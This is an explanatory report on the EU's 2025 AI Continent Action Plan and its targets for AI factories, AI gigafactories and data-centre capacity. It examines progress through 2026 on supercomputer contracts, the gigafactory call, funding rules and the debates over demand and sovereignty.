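# The EU's AI Continent Action Plan: its 2025 targets for AI factories, gigafactories and data centres, and progress toward them

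## What did the plan promise, and by when?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted the *AI Continent Action Plan* (COM(2025) 165) on 9 April 2025 to make the EU a leading place to develop and use artificial intelligence. The plan has five parts: computing infrastructure, data, the use of AI in industry and government, skills, and help complying with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. The infrastructure part contains the largest sums and the most concrete targets. In it, the Commission promised a network of publicly funded computing centres ("AI factories"), a handful of much larger sites ("AI gigafactories"), and a law to help companies triple the EU's data-centre capacity.

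The plan is a communication, a document in which the Commission sets out what it intends to do. It is not legally binding, so missing one of its dates is only a political matter. Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists the EU's legal acts, such as regulations and directives, but not communications. *Atypical acts*, a summary on the EU's official law site, EUR-Lex, counts communications among the instruments that developed through practice and "generally present new policy programmes". The terminology database Gaois defines a communication as a document "having no legal significance".

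### Where the plan came from

Most of the plan's contents predate it. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, proposed opening the EU's public supercomputers to AI start-ups, and the AI factories grew out of that idea. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that von der Leyen had requested. He argued that the EU should depend less on others in fields including computing and AI. Also in 2024, von der Leyen told Henna Virkkunen, the new commissioner for technology, to develop a Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), according to Marcelin's briefing for members of the European Parliament, *Cloud and AI development act* (2025).

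The Commission announced the gigafactories in January 2025, in a single sentence of *A Competitiveness Compass for the EU* (2025), its economic programme for the next five years. It planned to create them through the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). By April it had instead assigned them to an investment fund and the EU body that buys supercomputers, while the Act would still cover cloud services and data centres.

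Von der Leyen had announced the investment side, InvestAI, at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Most of the €200 billion total was not EU money. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she welcomed a pledge of €150 billion from industry and investors and offered to add €50 billion. More than 60 companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and the French AI developer Mistral, made the pledge. Fortune (2025) reported that international investors had earmarked the pledged sum for AI opportunities in Europe over five years.

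Of the €200 billion, €20 billion was for gigafactories. The Commission described a layered fund in *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), with shares offering different levels of risk and return. The EU budget would absorb part of the risk to attract other investors. The EU's initial contribution would come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, which funds research. In February the Commission planned to finance four gigafactories through the fund, and two months later it planned "up to 5" with the same €20 billion.

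### Factories, gigafactories and megawatts

Developers train an AI model by running very large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. They may then fine-tune it, or adapt it to a particular task with a smaller dataset. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Marcelin explains that a large language model needs a high-performance computer for training, whereas inference runs on servers scaled to the size of the model and the number of requests. All three tasks rely on AI processors, chips that carry out many calculations at once. The number of processors is a common but rough measure of a site, since a new chip can do several times the work of an old one.

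The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) carries out the public side of the plan. This EU legal and funding body, created in 2018, buys supercomputers together with member states. It had bought nine by mid-2024, according to EuroHPC JU (2024), and a change to its founding regulation on 9 July 2024 allowed it to acquire machines dedicated to AI and to run AI factories.

An AI factory combines an AI-optimised supercomputer with data, programming help, training courses and specialist staff. European companies, researchers and public authorities can apply for computing time, and start-ups and smaller firms get priority. The largest factories have up to 25,000 advanced AI processors. A country without such a supercomputer can set up an AI Factory Antenna, a support office that gives local users remote access to a factory abroad.

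The plan describes a gigafactory as a site with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors, built to develop and train the very largest models. Governments and the EU would contribute grants, and private companies would finance the rest. In February 2025 the Commission had spoken of "around" 100,000 chips. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the number in *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) and defined a gigafactory by its capabilities, including large-scale inference. The preamble mentions at least three to four times as many processors as the most powerful AI factories have, which is 75,000 to 100,000 based on the plan's figure of 25,000 for those factories. A site with 80,000 processors would therefore fall short of the 2025 description but could satisfy the 2026 one.

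Data-centre capacity is a much wider category that covers every building full of servers in the EU. Most of these buildings are private, and many run ordinary cloud services such as storage and office software. The industry measures their size in megawatts (MW) of electrical power, or in gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW). Operators replace the chips every few years, but the grid connection and cooling system set a lasting limit on how much equipment a building can run.

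### The targets

These are the infrastructure targets as the Commission set them in April 2025.

| Target | Measure | Deadline | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI factories | 13 selected factories "fully operational" | End of 2025 in the plan; "by 2026" in the factsheet | EuroHPC and host countries |
| New supercomputers | Nine AI-optimised machines bought and installed | 2025/26 | EuroHPC and host countries |
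| Upgraded supercomputer | AI capabilities added to one existing machine | 2025/26 | EuroHPC and Spain |
| EuroHPC's AI computing capacity | More than triple the level of April 2025 | None of its own; follows from the machines above | EuroHPC |
| Investment in supercomputers and AI factories | €10 billion | 2021–2027 | EU and member states |
| Official gigafactory call | Publication of the call | Q4 2025 | EuroHPC |
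| AI gigafactories | Up to five, each with over 100,000 processors | None | Public-private consortia, with EuroHPC |
| Gigafactory finance | €20 billion "mobilised" through InvestAI | Fund to be defined in Q3/Q4 2025; none for the money | Commission and European Investment Bank Group |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Adoption of a proposal | Q4 2025 to Q1 2026 | Commission |
| EU data-centre capacity | At least tripled | Five to seven years (April 2030 to April 2032) | Commission through the CADA; private companies build |
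| Data-centre needs | Capacity that meets the needs of businesses and public administrations | 2035 | As above |

EuroHPC had already selected all 13 factories, seven in December 2024 and six in March 2025, so the promise was to get them running. The nine new machines and one upgrade, to MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, cover only ten of them. The European Commission accounts for the other three in the plan's annex. It lists Germany's JUPITER, due to open in mid-2025, and Greece's DAEDALUS, then being installed, as existing supercomputers. France's Alice Recoque was already being procured.

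Some of the promises in the table are procedural, such as publishing a call, defining a fund or proposing a law. These are the easiest to check, because each is due in a named quarter and should produce a document. The Commission also has the most control over them, though not full control. For example, EuroHPC's regulation did not give EuroHPC a sufficient basis for supporting gigafactories, and only the Council could amend that regulation. Keeping a procedural promise also doesn't produce any computing power by itself. A call has to attract bidders who can raise the money, and a proposal becomes law only once the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

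The promises about outcomes, such as machines running and gigawatts built, matter more but have looser terms. They depend on host governments, chip suppliers, investors and electricity grids. The gigafactories have no opening date. "Up to five" sets a maximum but no minimum, so building one gigafactory, or strictly speaking none, would be consistent with the text.

### Where the wording makes a target hard to judge

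The Commission gave several deadlines for the AI factories. In its list of key actions, it planned to "set up and deploy" the selected factories and their services in the second quarter of 2025. Elsewhere in the same document, it wrote that all selected factories and antennas would be "fully operational" by the end of that year. The accompanying factsheet lists "13 AI factories by 2026", and the Commission's website lists "At least 13 operational AI factories by 2026". "By 2026" could mean before the year begins, which would match the end-of-2025 deadline, or during 2026, which would allow up to twelve more months.

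"Operational" is harder to interpret. The Commission expected to install the nine new supercomputers in 2025 and 2026, so it evidently thought that a factory could be fully operational before its own machine arrived. According to the annex, the proposal for the French factory was to open it at once with access to existing national supercomputers, while the purchase of Alice Recoque went on. On this reading, a factory is operational once it has staff, users and access to a supercomputer, even one it doesn't own. A reader of the factsheet would more naturally expect 13 working AI supercomputers. The two tests can give very different results for the same factory, so a fair assessment has to report both. Von der Leyen used even looser language in Paris, saying that "we have set up a record of 12 AI factories" on a day when the Commission had announced seven and was about to name more.

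The number of factories covered by "all selected" also changed during 2025. A further call for factories was open in April, and the network grew to 19 on 10 October, according to Agence Europe's *Six new AI factories added to Europe's artificial intelligence development network* (2025). Taken literally, the end-of-2025 deadline left the six newcomers less than three months, so it is more sensible to apply it only to the 13 factories named in the annex.

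To "mobilise" €20 billion means to bring about that much investment from all sources together. The EU's own share, for which the plan gives no figure, may be a small part of it. The factsheet lists "€20 billion mobilised by InvestAI" as though this had already happened, but the Commission and the European Investment Bank Group had yet to define the fund. The sum is roughly consistent with an indicative estimate of €3–5 billion per gigafactory in a Council of the European Union document on the change to EuroHPC's regulation. Five gigafactories would therefore need €15–25 billion.

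The €10 billion for factories is firmer because it is public investment, but not all of it is new or for factories. In the plan, it covers "supercomputing infrastructures and AI Factories" from 2021, four years before the plan and three years before EuroHPC could run an AI factory. The factsheet lists the same €10 billion simply as the factories' budget.

Two of the targets involve tripling, and neither has a starting figure. The narrower one, for EuroHPC's AI computing capacity, covers only the public machines, and the nine purchases and the upgrade are supposed to deliver the increase. It has no stated unit either, so an outsider has to reconstruct the April 2025 level from each supercomputer's specifications.

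The data-centre target has the same gap on a far larger scale. The plan states it without a figure in megawatts, and the 12.4 GW baseline now in use comes from elsewhere. The range of five to seven years also matters, because tripling capacity in five years requires growth of about 25 per cent a year, compared with about 17 per cent over seven. The European Commission wrote that permits for a data centre often take more than 48 months. At that pace, a company that applied on the day the plan appeared could start building in spring 2029, a year before the five-year deadline. Meeting that deadline therefore depends largely on projects that were already under way in 2025, or on a law that had yet to be proposed. In its answers to common questions, the Commission presents the tripling as an aim of that law, so it is somewhat unclear whether capacity that the market would have added anyway would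 count.

The target of tripling data centre capacity also applies to all capacity in the EU, whoever owns it, although the Commission complained in the plan that the EU relies on infrastructure that other regions control. Marcelin cites findings that American technology companies own most European data centres and that three of them hold 65 per cent of the EU cloud market. If the same companies built all the new capacity, the EU would meet its target but still depend on them.

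The plan gives no figure for 2035. Capacity should by then meet the needs of EU businesses and public administrations, or "fully" meet them according to the Commission's answers, but the plan doesn't forecast those needs or explain how to measure them.

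## Are the AI factories running?

Most of the 13 factories in the plan are serving users, but largely on older or borrowed supercomputers. By the end of August 2026, EuroHPC had ordered six of the ten machines (nine new, one upgrade) that the Commission promised for 2025/26. The most expensive of the six won't open until 2027. The network has nominally grown to 19 factories.

### How the network grew to 19

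EuroHPC chose the hosts in three rounds. In December 2024 it picked Barcelona, Bologna, Stuttgart, Luxembourg, Kajaani in Finland, Linköping in Sweden and a site in Greece. Five of these seven were to have new supercomputers by the end of 2026, according to Data Center Dynamics' *EuroHPC JU names seven AI factory hosting sites*. On 12 March 2025 EuroHPC added sites in Austria, Bulgaria, France, Poland and Slovenia, and a second German site at Jülich (Institute of Physics Belgrade, *Additional AI Factories to Strengthen Europe's AI Leadership*, 2025). On 10 October it announced the last six, in Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain (EuroHPC JU, 2025). Germany, Poland and Spain have two factories each, so the 19 factories are in 16 countries.

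Three days later the Commission announced 13 Antennas. ERA Portal Austria (2025) lists seven in the EU (Belgium, Cyprus, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and Slovakia) and six outside it (Iceland, Moldova, North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom). With them, 23 of the 27 member states host a factory or an Antenna.

In April 2026 the Commission marked the plan's first anniversary with a list of achievements on its Futurium site, beginning with "19 AI factories, 13 antennas". Both figures refer to hosts that EuroHPC had selected. By the end of that month, EuroHPC had signed contracts for four of the ten machines.

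### Open, but on older machines

All 19 AI factories have selected hosts, but a factory is more usefully counted as operational once companies can get advice and run their software on some supercomputer. At least ten of the original 13 met that test by mid-January 2026. Barcelona, Kajaani, Linköping, Luxembourg and Stuttgart had been offering services since April 2025. Bologna, Sofia and Maribor in Slovenia were temporarily offering time on existing machines, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026), a presentation from January. Users could try Jülich's JUPITER supercomputer from May 2025. Vienna began a pilot in July 2025 and helps users get time on machines such as Leonardo in Bologna, although the source for this, HumanXAI (2026), is a minor website.

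There is less evidence that the other three factories are running. In January the Greek factory's supercomputer was still being installed, the French one was being procured and the one in Poznań, Poland, was "in preparation". France had planned to start its factory on national supercomputers in the meantime.

AI factories without their own machines vary in what they offer. The HammerHAI factory in Stuttgart gives companies test access to its partners' computers, lets them send requests to large language models, and offers courses and consulting, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). These services are useful, but they add little computing power to what Europe already had.

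The European Commission seems to require more than an open service desk before it counts a factory as operational. It wrote on its website that work "has begun" on the 19 factories and that it expected most of them to be operational by the end of 2026. In the plan, it had promised that all the selected factories would be operational a year earlier than that.

### The ten machines

The table covers the nine new supercomputers and the upgrade in the plan's annex. Prices include installation and maintenance, and a dash means no figure is available.

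| Machine | Contract | Latest reported state | AI processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MareNostrum 5 upgrade, Barcelona | January 2026, about €129 million | Installation due to start in early 2026 | – |
| HammerHAI, Stuttgart | March 2026, €55 million | Operation due in second half of 2026 | – |
| Mimer, Linköping | April 2026, €29.8 million | Installation due to start in 2026 | 400 |
| IT4LIA, Italy | April 2026 | Ordered | – |
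| MeluXina-AI, Luxembourg | July 2026, €80 million | Installation due to start in autumn 2026 | 1,008 |
| LUMI-AI, Kajaani | August 2026, €387.8 million | Due to open to users in 2027 | – |
| AI:AT, Vienna | None by 31 August 2026 | In preparation in January 2026 | – |
| Discoverer++, Sofia | None by 31 August 2026 | In preparation in January 2026 | – |
| PIAST, Poznań | None by 31 August 2026 | In preparation in January 2026 | – |
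| SLAIF, Maribor | None by 31 August 2026 | In preparation in January 2026 | – |

EuroHPC signed the first of these contracts, for Barcelona, on 26 January 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *Contract Signed to Boost MareNostrum 5's AI Capabilities*, 2026). The tenders had started on time. The plan scheduled the first ones for the second or third quarter of 2025, and EuroHPC opened Stuttgart's in April, Linköping's and Kajaani's in May, and Barcelona's in July. The contracts followed about 11 months later for Stuttgart and for Linköping, where EuroHPC chose the French manufacturer Bull (EuroHPC JU, 2026), and 15 months later for Kajaani. Luxembourg's tender didn't open until February 2026.

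EuroHPC signed the LUMI-AI contract on 31 August, and its executive director, Anders Jensen, called it the sixth AI factory contract (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The other five are those above it in the table, so Vienna, Sofia, Poznań and Maribor had no contract at that date. Even Stuttgart, where delivery was quick, allowed at least three months between contract and first use. It is therefore unlikely that more than five of the ten will be in service by the end of 2026.

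Published processor counts are small. Mimer will have 400 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI processor), according to NAISS's *Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory*. MeluXina-AI will have 1,008 across two sites (EuroHPC JU, 2026). EuroHPC JU had earlier promised more than 2,100 accelerators for the Luxembourg factory. The machine won't necessarily be weaker, since the planned chip may also have changed.

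Several other supercomputers are easy to confuse with these ten. LISA, an AI-focused upgrade of Leonardo, opened in June 2026 and that November entered the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Italian factory uses LISA, but the plan's annex lists it separately from the factory's "upcoming" machine. EuroHPC ordered two others, JUPITER and France's Alice Recoque, outside the factory programme. JUPITER came fifth in the same ranking, and Alice Recoque is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EuroHPC's frequently repeated total of 12 procured supercomputers also seems to leave out the factory machines, because the total was 12 when it signed the first factory contract in January and still 12 after the sixth.

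### Has AI computing capacity tripled?

The Commission expected these ten machines to more than triple EuroHPC's AI computing capacity. Checking this would require two totals: how many AI calculations per second all EuroHPC machines could perform in April 2025, and how many they can perform once the ten are running. EuroHPC doesn't appear to publish either total, but its *Our Supercomputers* page lists each machine's performance.

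The January presentation gives total capacity as measured by Linpack, a benchmark in which a computer solves a large system of equations. Linpack uses long, precise numbers, as scientific simulations do. AI developers mostly use shorter numbers, which the same chips process much faster, so a Linpack score is a poor guide to AI capacity. EuroHPC JU put the eight systems then in operation at about 900 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). It expected three more, JUPITER, Greece's DAEDALUS and Sweden's Arrhenius, to raise the total to about 2,000. They would also increase the number of GPUs from 30,324 to about 57,400, and the added chips are newer than most of the old ones. AI capacity has therefore grown a lot since April 2025, perhaps by nearly as much as the Commission promised, but the growth did not come from the ten machines the Commission was counting on.

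For the new machines, EuroHPC quotes peak AI performance instead of Linpack scores, and the two cannot meaningfully be added together. It gives more than 20 exaflops (1 exaflop is 1,000 petaflops) for Luxembourg and more than 15 for Stuttgart.

A rough estimate is still possible from LUMI-AI, which EuroHPC JU expects to have ten times the AI capacity of LUMI, the existing machine in Kajaani. Adding ten LUMIs would more than triple the network's total if LUMI supplied over a fifth of it in April 2025. It probably did, because in the plan the European Commission ranked LUMI eighth in the world, just ahead of Leonardo (ninth) and MareNostrum 5 (eleventh), and EuroHPC's other machines at the time were much smaller. LUMI-AI alone would then be enough to keep the promise, but only in the second half of 2027, when it should start work. The estimate also assumes that EuroHPC compared the two machines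 using numbers of the same length, but EuroHPC didn't say whether it had.

### Who gets time on them

Applicants must be based in the EU, another country that takes part in EuroHPC (such as Norway or the United Kingdom), or a country associated with the EU's Horizon Europe or Digital Europe funding programmes. They can apply through EuroHPC's website. EuroHPC and the host split each machine's time in proportion to what they paid, so each gets half in Linköping.

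Companies can choose from three kinds of access, called "playground", "fast lane" and "large scale", while scientists and EU research projects have a separate route. The calls for companies are always open, according to a press release from EuroHPC JU (2025). Eligible users of the Stuttgart machine will pay nothing.

There seems to be no public count of how many companies have received computing time across the whole network of AI factories, and no audit of what users did with their time. Linköping's factory supported more than 200 companies in its first year, but that figure includes help with data, training courses and technical advice, so some of them may never have used a supercomputer. Vienna's had helped more than 40 organisations, including public bodies, by May 2026, according to HumanXAI. The largest figure cited, 2,334 projects, is not specific to the factories. It covers everything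 EuroHPC has granted since December 2021, including conventional science such as simulations.

There is better evidence that demand exceeds supply. In August 2026, Evangelos Floros, EuroHPC's head of infrastructure, told reporters that it was turning down some applications for lack of capacity, though he expected some relief from late 2026 as more systems came online (Marchandon, *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity*, Reuters). Floros did not say how many applications were rejected, and free computing time would attract many applicants in any case. But some users are serious AI developers. The French cloud company OVHcloud completed the initial training of a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) on JUPITER, and the Italian start-up Domyn is training its own model on EuroHPC machines.

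### Are the sites too small and too scattered?

Critics object that the EU has spread its money over many modest machines while commercial developers concentrate theirs in a few huge clusters. The EU's machines are small compared with its planned gigafactories. Mimer's 400 processors are 0.4 per cent of the 100,000 planned for a gigafactory. w.media's *€70 Million Gaia AI Factory to be established in Poland* (2026) gives a little over 1,000 for the machine planned in Kraków, one of the six late additions. The five machines with known prices will cost about €680 million together, less than a quarter of the lowest estimate for one gigafactory. Users cannot easily combine the machines to train a large model, because the processors must constantly exchange data over very fast links, normally within one site.

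The think tank interface argues in *The European Union's AI Factories* that the factories mostly offer general-purpose infrastructure and do little to build on regional strengths. EuroHPC describes them as specialised, but the plan's annex gives some support to interface's view, since eight of the 13 factories name health or healthcare as a key sector. The think tank also expects factories near large pools of AI talent to attract more commercial users, while regions with less technology may struggle to turn a nearby supercomputer into new business.

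EuroHPC designs the AI factories' new machines primarily for start-ups and smaller firms, and also opens them to researchers. Someone adapting an existing model to Swedish medical records, for example, may need a few dozen processors for a week and would benefit more from a local expert than from a bigger cluster. The planned gigafactories are meant for training the largest models.

This answers the complaint about size well, but the complaint about scatter less well. Advice has to be local, but computers can be used remotely, which is why the Antennas exist. National funding probably explains much of the spread, since host countries and their partners pay about half the cost of each machine and may prefer to have it at home. Even so, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland joined Finland in the LUMI-AI consortium, which is paying half the cost of its machine, by far the most expensive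 ordered so far.

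## What has become of the gigafactories?

No gigafactory exists yet, and EuroHPC has not chosen anyone to build one. It opened the official call for bids on 30 July 2026, seven months after the plan's deadline, and raised the maximum number of sites from five to seven. Bids for the three largest sites were due on 3 December 2026, and bids for the other four are due on 4 February 2027. The Commission hopes for about €30 billion of total investment, of which the EU has so far committed €1 billion.

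### From expressions of interest to bids

As an informal first step, the Commission and EuroHPC invited companies, investors and governments in April 2025 to say whether they might build a gigafactory. By the 20 June deadline they had received 76 non-binding responses, naming 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). A later Commission page counts 77 responses. The respondents expected to buy at least three million GPUs in total. Sixty sites of the size described in the plan would need six million, so probably many respondents had smaller sites in mind.

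The official call was due by the end of 2025. That December, Virkkunen said it would open around January or February, and the Commission was still planning five sites, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence gigafactories reality*. The delay was partly legal, because the Council did not amend EuroHPC's founding regulation to cover gigafactories until 16 January 2026, with Regulation 2026/150. The Commission then expected to publish the call by the end of March, according to its *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities*, but missed that date by four months.

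Governments may account for some of the remaining delay. EuroHPC buys computing time from the gigafactories jointly with member states, so it first needed their signatures and money. Eighteen had signed the purchasing agreement by the launch, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*, which reproduces the Commission's announcement. Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands were among the nine that had not. A signatory owes nothing if EuroHPC selects no gigafactory in its territory, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*.

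National budgets also delayed the bidding. EuroHPC first set a deadline of 12 November 2026, then moved it to 3 December. On 5 November it gave the medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027, so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The business association EAIF (2026) had warned in March that governments would struggle to commit such sums on a tight timetable. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) attributed the first extension to a lack of bids, but bidders had little reason to submit by then, three weeks before the original deadline. EuroHPC doesn't appear to have announced how many bids for the large sites arrived by 3 December.

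Some bidders are known. Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia and three other companies want to spread a gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Evertiq, *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics*, 2026). In Czechia, the broadcasting and data-centre company České Radiokomunikace hopes to expand a site it is already building near Prague. Its project manager complained to the news site Lupa.cz that yet another unexpected delay looked unprofessional (Sedlák, *Sliby vs. realita*). Competition for the three large sites could be stiff, since Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain all back plans for one (Haeck, *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*, 2026).

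EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027, based on a November deadline. That deadline has since moved back three weeks for the large sites and twelve for the medium ones, so a decision on the medium sites is more likely in spring. The Action Plan set no deadline for opening the gigafactories, but winners must now open them within 18 months of signing their contracts. When the call opened, Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the expected date. Late 2028 now seems more realistic for the medium sites, even without further delays.

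### How large would they be?

EuroHPC split the call into medium and large sites, each built in two phases. The figures below are per site and come from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). The processor counts are minimums, and "power" means the electricity available to the computing equipment and its supporting systems.

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
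| Processors, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Power, phase 1 (indicative) | 15–30 MW | 20–50 MW |
| EU money, phase 1 | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| Processors, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power, phase 2 (minimum) | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The plan's threshold of 100,000 processors therefore still applies to only three of the seven sites, and only in phase 2. Early press coverage wrongly reported at least 100,000 chips for every site, as in the Associated Press story *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (ABC News, 2026) and *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026).

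The counting method has also changed. EuroHPC measures the sites in equivalents of the H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. A newer chip with four times the performance counts as four, so 25,000 of them would meet the requirement for 100,000. This measures computing power more fairly than a plain count of chips, but it also makes the target easier to reach each year, because the requirement stays fixed while chips improve. EuroHPC rewards bidders who offer the latest hardware, and they may build more than the minimum, but without extra EU money.

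In phase 1, a medium gigafactory could open at only about the size of JUPITER, the most powerful existing AI factory, which has about 24,000 H100-equivalents by EuroHPC's estimate. All seven sites together would have at least 220,000 processors in phase 1 and 600,000 in phase 2. The phase 2 total is higher than the 500,000 implied by the plan's five sites, but it depends on money that the EU has not yet committed.

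American companies have already passed these sizes. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI was running 100,000 H100s at one site in Memphis, Tennessee, and the largest sites have grown since. A large gigafactory would match the Memphis site's 2024 size in phase 2. EU money for that phase can't arrive before 2028, and the builders then have up to 12 months to expand, so 2029 is a reasonable guess. That would put Europe's largest publicly supported sites about five years behind xAI's first one. They could still be useful for adapting models, running them and training fairly large ones, but they would probably be too small to compete at the frontier on their own.

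A gigafactory may consist of several sites in one or more countries. At least one site must have 75,000 processors by phase 2, and the others can be smaller. This rule partly addresses the scattering of processors across sites, which also affects the AI factories, because it guarantees one place where developers could train a big model. The Nordic and Baltic consortium, for example, could not divide 100,000 processors equally among its four countries.

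The medium category also lets the EU afford seven sites. Over both phases, a large site can receive up to €1 billion of EU money and a medium one up to €500 million. Three large and four medium sites would cost the EU at most €5 billion, the same as five large ones. EuroHPC expects the seven to be in at least seven member states, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), so more governments could benefit than under the original plan.

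### Who pays?

Under Regulation 2026/150, the EU and member states can support a gigafactory by paying part of the cost of its computing equipment or by promising to buy computing time worth an equivalent amount. EuroHPC chose the second option, which makes public bodies an "anchor customer", a buyer that commits in advance to a large share of a facility's output. Banks and investors are more willing to finance a project with guaranteed income.

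A consortium spending €600 million on computing equipment for phase 1 of a medium site would have to raise that money itself, along with the cost of the building, site preparation and running expenses. The EU would then buy computing time worth up to 17 per cent of the equipment cost or €100 million, whichever is lower. Since 17 per cent here is €102 million, the €100 million limit would apply. The host country, alone or with others, would have to at least match the EU's contribution. France plans to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. That is just enough to match the EU's maximum share of one medium site in phase 1.

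The consortium in this example would receive about €200 million from public bodies in instalments over five years, or about €40 million a year. The payments start only after the site has opened and passed a technical audit. This protects taxpayers if construction fails, but the builders have to cover all the costs until then. They also have to recover the other €400 million, and everything they spent on buildings and electricity, from other customers.

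The EU's phase 1 purchases for all seven sites come to €1 billion (€100 million for each of four sites and €200 million for each of the other three). This money is in the current EU budget, which runs to the end of 2027. Another €4 billion for phase 2 depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which the EU had not adopted when it launched the call. If member states match both amounts, public funding will total €10 billion. The Commission expects at least €20 billion more from private investors.

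The €30 billion total is about €4.3 billion per site. EuroHPC estimates that a gigafactory costs at least €4–5 billion, so the total is plausible but near the bottom of the range. The plan's original €20 billion included private money, so the comparable figure is now €30 billion, not the €10 billion that Sedlák cites in writing that the Commission has halved the sum. Per site, that is a small increase from €4 billion.

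Adding the public and private sums is somewhat misleading, though. The public €10 billion is what public customers will pay the gigafactories after they open, so the consortia first have to finance the whole cost. They can borrow against the public contracts, but in phase 1 those contracts are worth only about €2 billion across all seven sites, or 7 per cent of the total.

The 17 per cent cap also makes the planned sums hard to reconcile. A large site could receive the full €1 billion from the EU only if it spent almost €5.9 billion on computing equipment, which is more than EuroHPC's estimate for an entire gigafactory. For the EU to spend its full €5 billion, the seven consortia would have to buy more than €29 billion of equipment, which would leave almost nothing of the €30 billion for buildings and power connections. Either the consortia will have to invest considerably more than €30 billion,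 or the public contribution will be smaller than the €10 billion the Commission announced.

### Who would use them?

The Commission justifies the gigafactories mainly by arguing that Europe depends too much on American computing. Virkkunen called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe". In a June 2026 report to the European Parliament, quoted by ABC News, the Commission warned that European businesses and authorities would otherwise continue to rely on American AI providers. It argued that this dependence exposes data to foreign governments and risks interruptions to services.

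Public bodies will not fill the sites by themselves, so the consortia need other large customers. EuroHPC asks bidders for evidence of demand, such as letters of intent or signed contracts, and accepts it from companies anywhere in the world. It mentions hyperscalers, the very large cloud providers (chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google). These companies could rent part of a gigafactory and use it to sell services to their own customers, without meeting all the rules on European control that apply to the rest of the site.

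The think tank Open Future objects to this in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), arguing that the companies with enough demand to make a gigafactory profitable are likely to include the ones whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. EAIF had raised the same concern before the call opened. It wanted EuroHPC to reserve capacity for European users, give priority to start-ups, smaller companies and researchers, and require prior approval for anyone else.

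EuroHPC did this only in part. It keeps the sites open to users worldwide, but each consortium must screen every user, including those who get access through a hyperscaler. A public supervisory body must approve access for foreign companies that might threaten the EU's strategic interests or security. A company under European control must lead each project, staff inside the EU must run the critical systems, and operating data must stay in the EU. Bidders that start with a few big customers must also present a plan, with dates, for attracting a broader range of European customers.

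These rules would make it hard for a foreign company to take over a gigafactory or read other users' data. They would do much less to stop a hyperscaler from renting a large part of the capacity. The plan to diversify counts toward a bid's score but is not a condition of entry, so a consortium with a weak plan could still win with an otherwise strong bid. Investors may also prefer one long contract with a company like Microsoft to many short ones with start-ups.

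Public users get a guaranteed share of computing time, but its size will depend on the prices that each consortium offers. EuroHPC has specified that the time it buys first at the medium sites will be split equally between platforms on which developers build and train their own models and ready-made AI services for public administrations and smaller companies. At the large sites the split is 60 to 40. For exceptionally heavy jobs, such as training a large foundation model, the consortium has to provide the processors in a single block only "on a best-efforts basis". This is a weak guarantee for a programme that the Commission originally justified by the need to train the very largest models in Europe.

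Open Future also objects that nobody has shown that Europe needs gigafactories. It argues that building them ahead of demand steers European AI towards methods that require enormous amounts of computing. The evidence on demand is mixed. EuroHPC is already turning applicants away from its supercomputers, but many of them pay nothing, and a commercial gigafactory has to charge. The 76 expressions of interest came mostly from companies that wanted to build or supply gigafactories, so they are poor evidence that anyone wants to use one.

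The evidence from Czechia is better. České Radiokomunikace has signed agreements with the Spanish company Multiverse Computing and Germany's Polarise, which together want tens of megawatts, according to Sedlák. A medium site needs only 15–30 MW in phase 1, so two or three customers of that size could fill it. Phase 2 requires at least 120 MW, so a consortium would need many more such customers or a hyperscaler. Electricity prices will make them harder to attract, since power in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to the same Commission report.

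The purchase model places most of this risk on private investors. If customers fail to appear, the consortium loses money first, while public bodies pay only for the computing time they ordered. The bids should therefore be a useful test of demand, especially if they include firm contracts with European customers.

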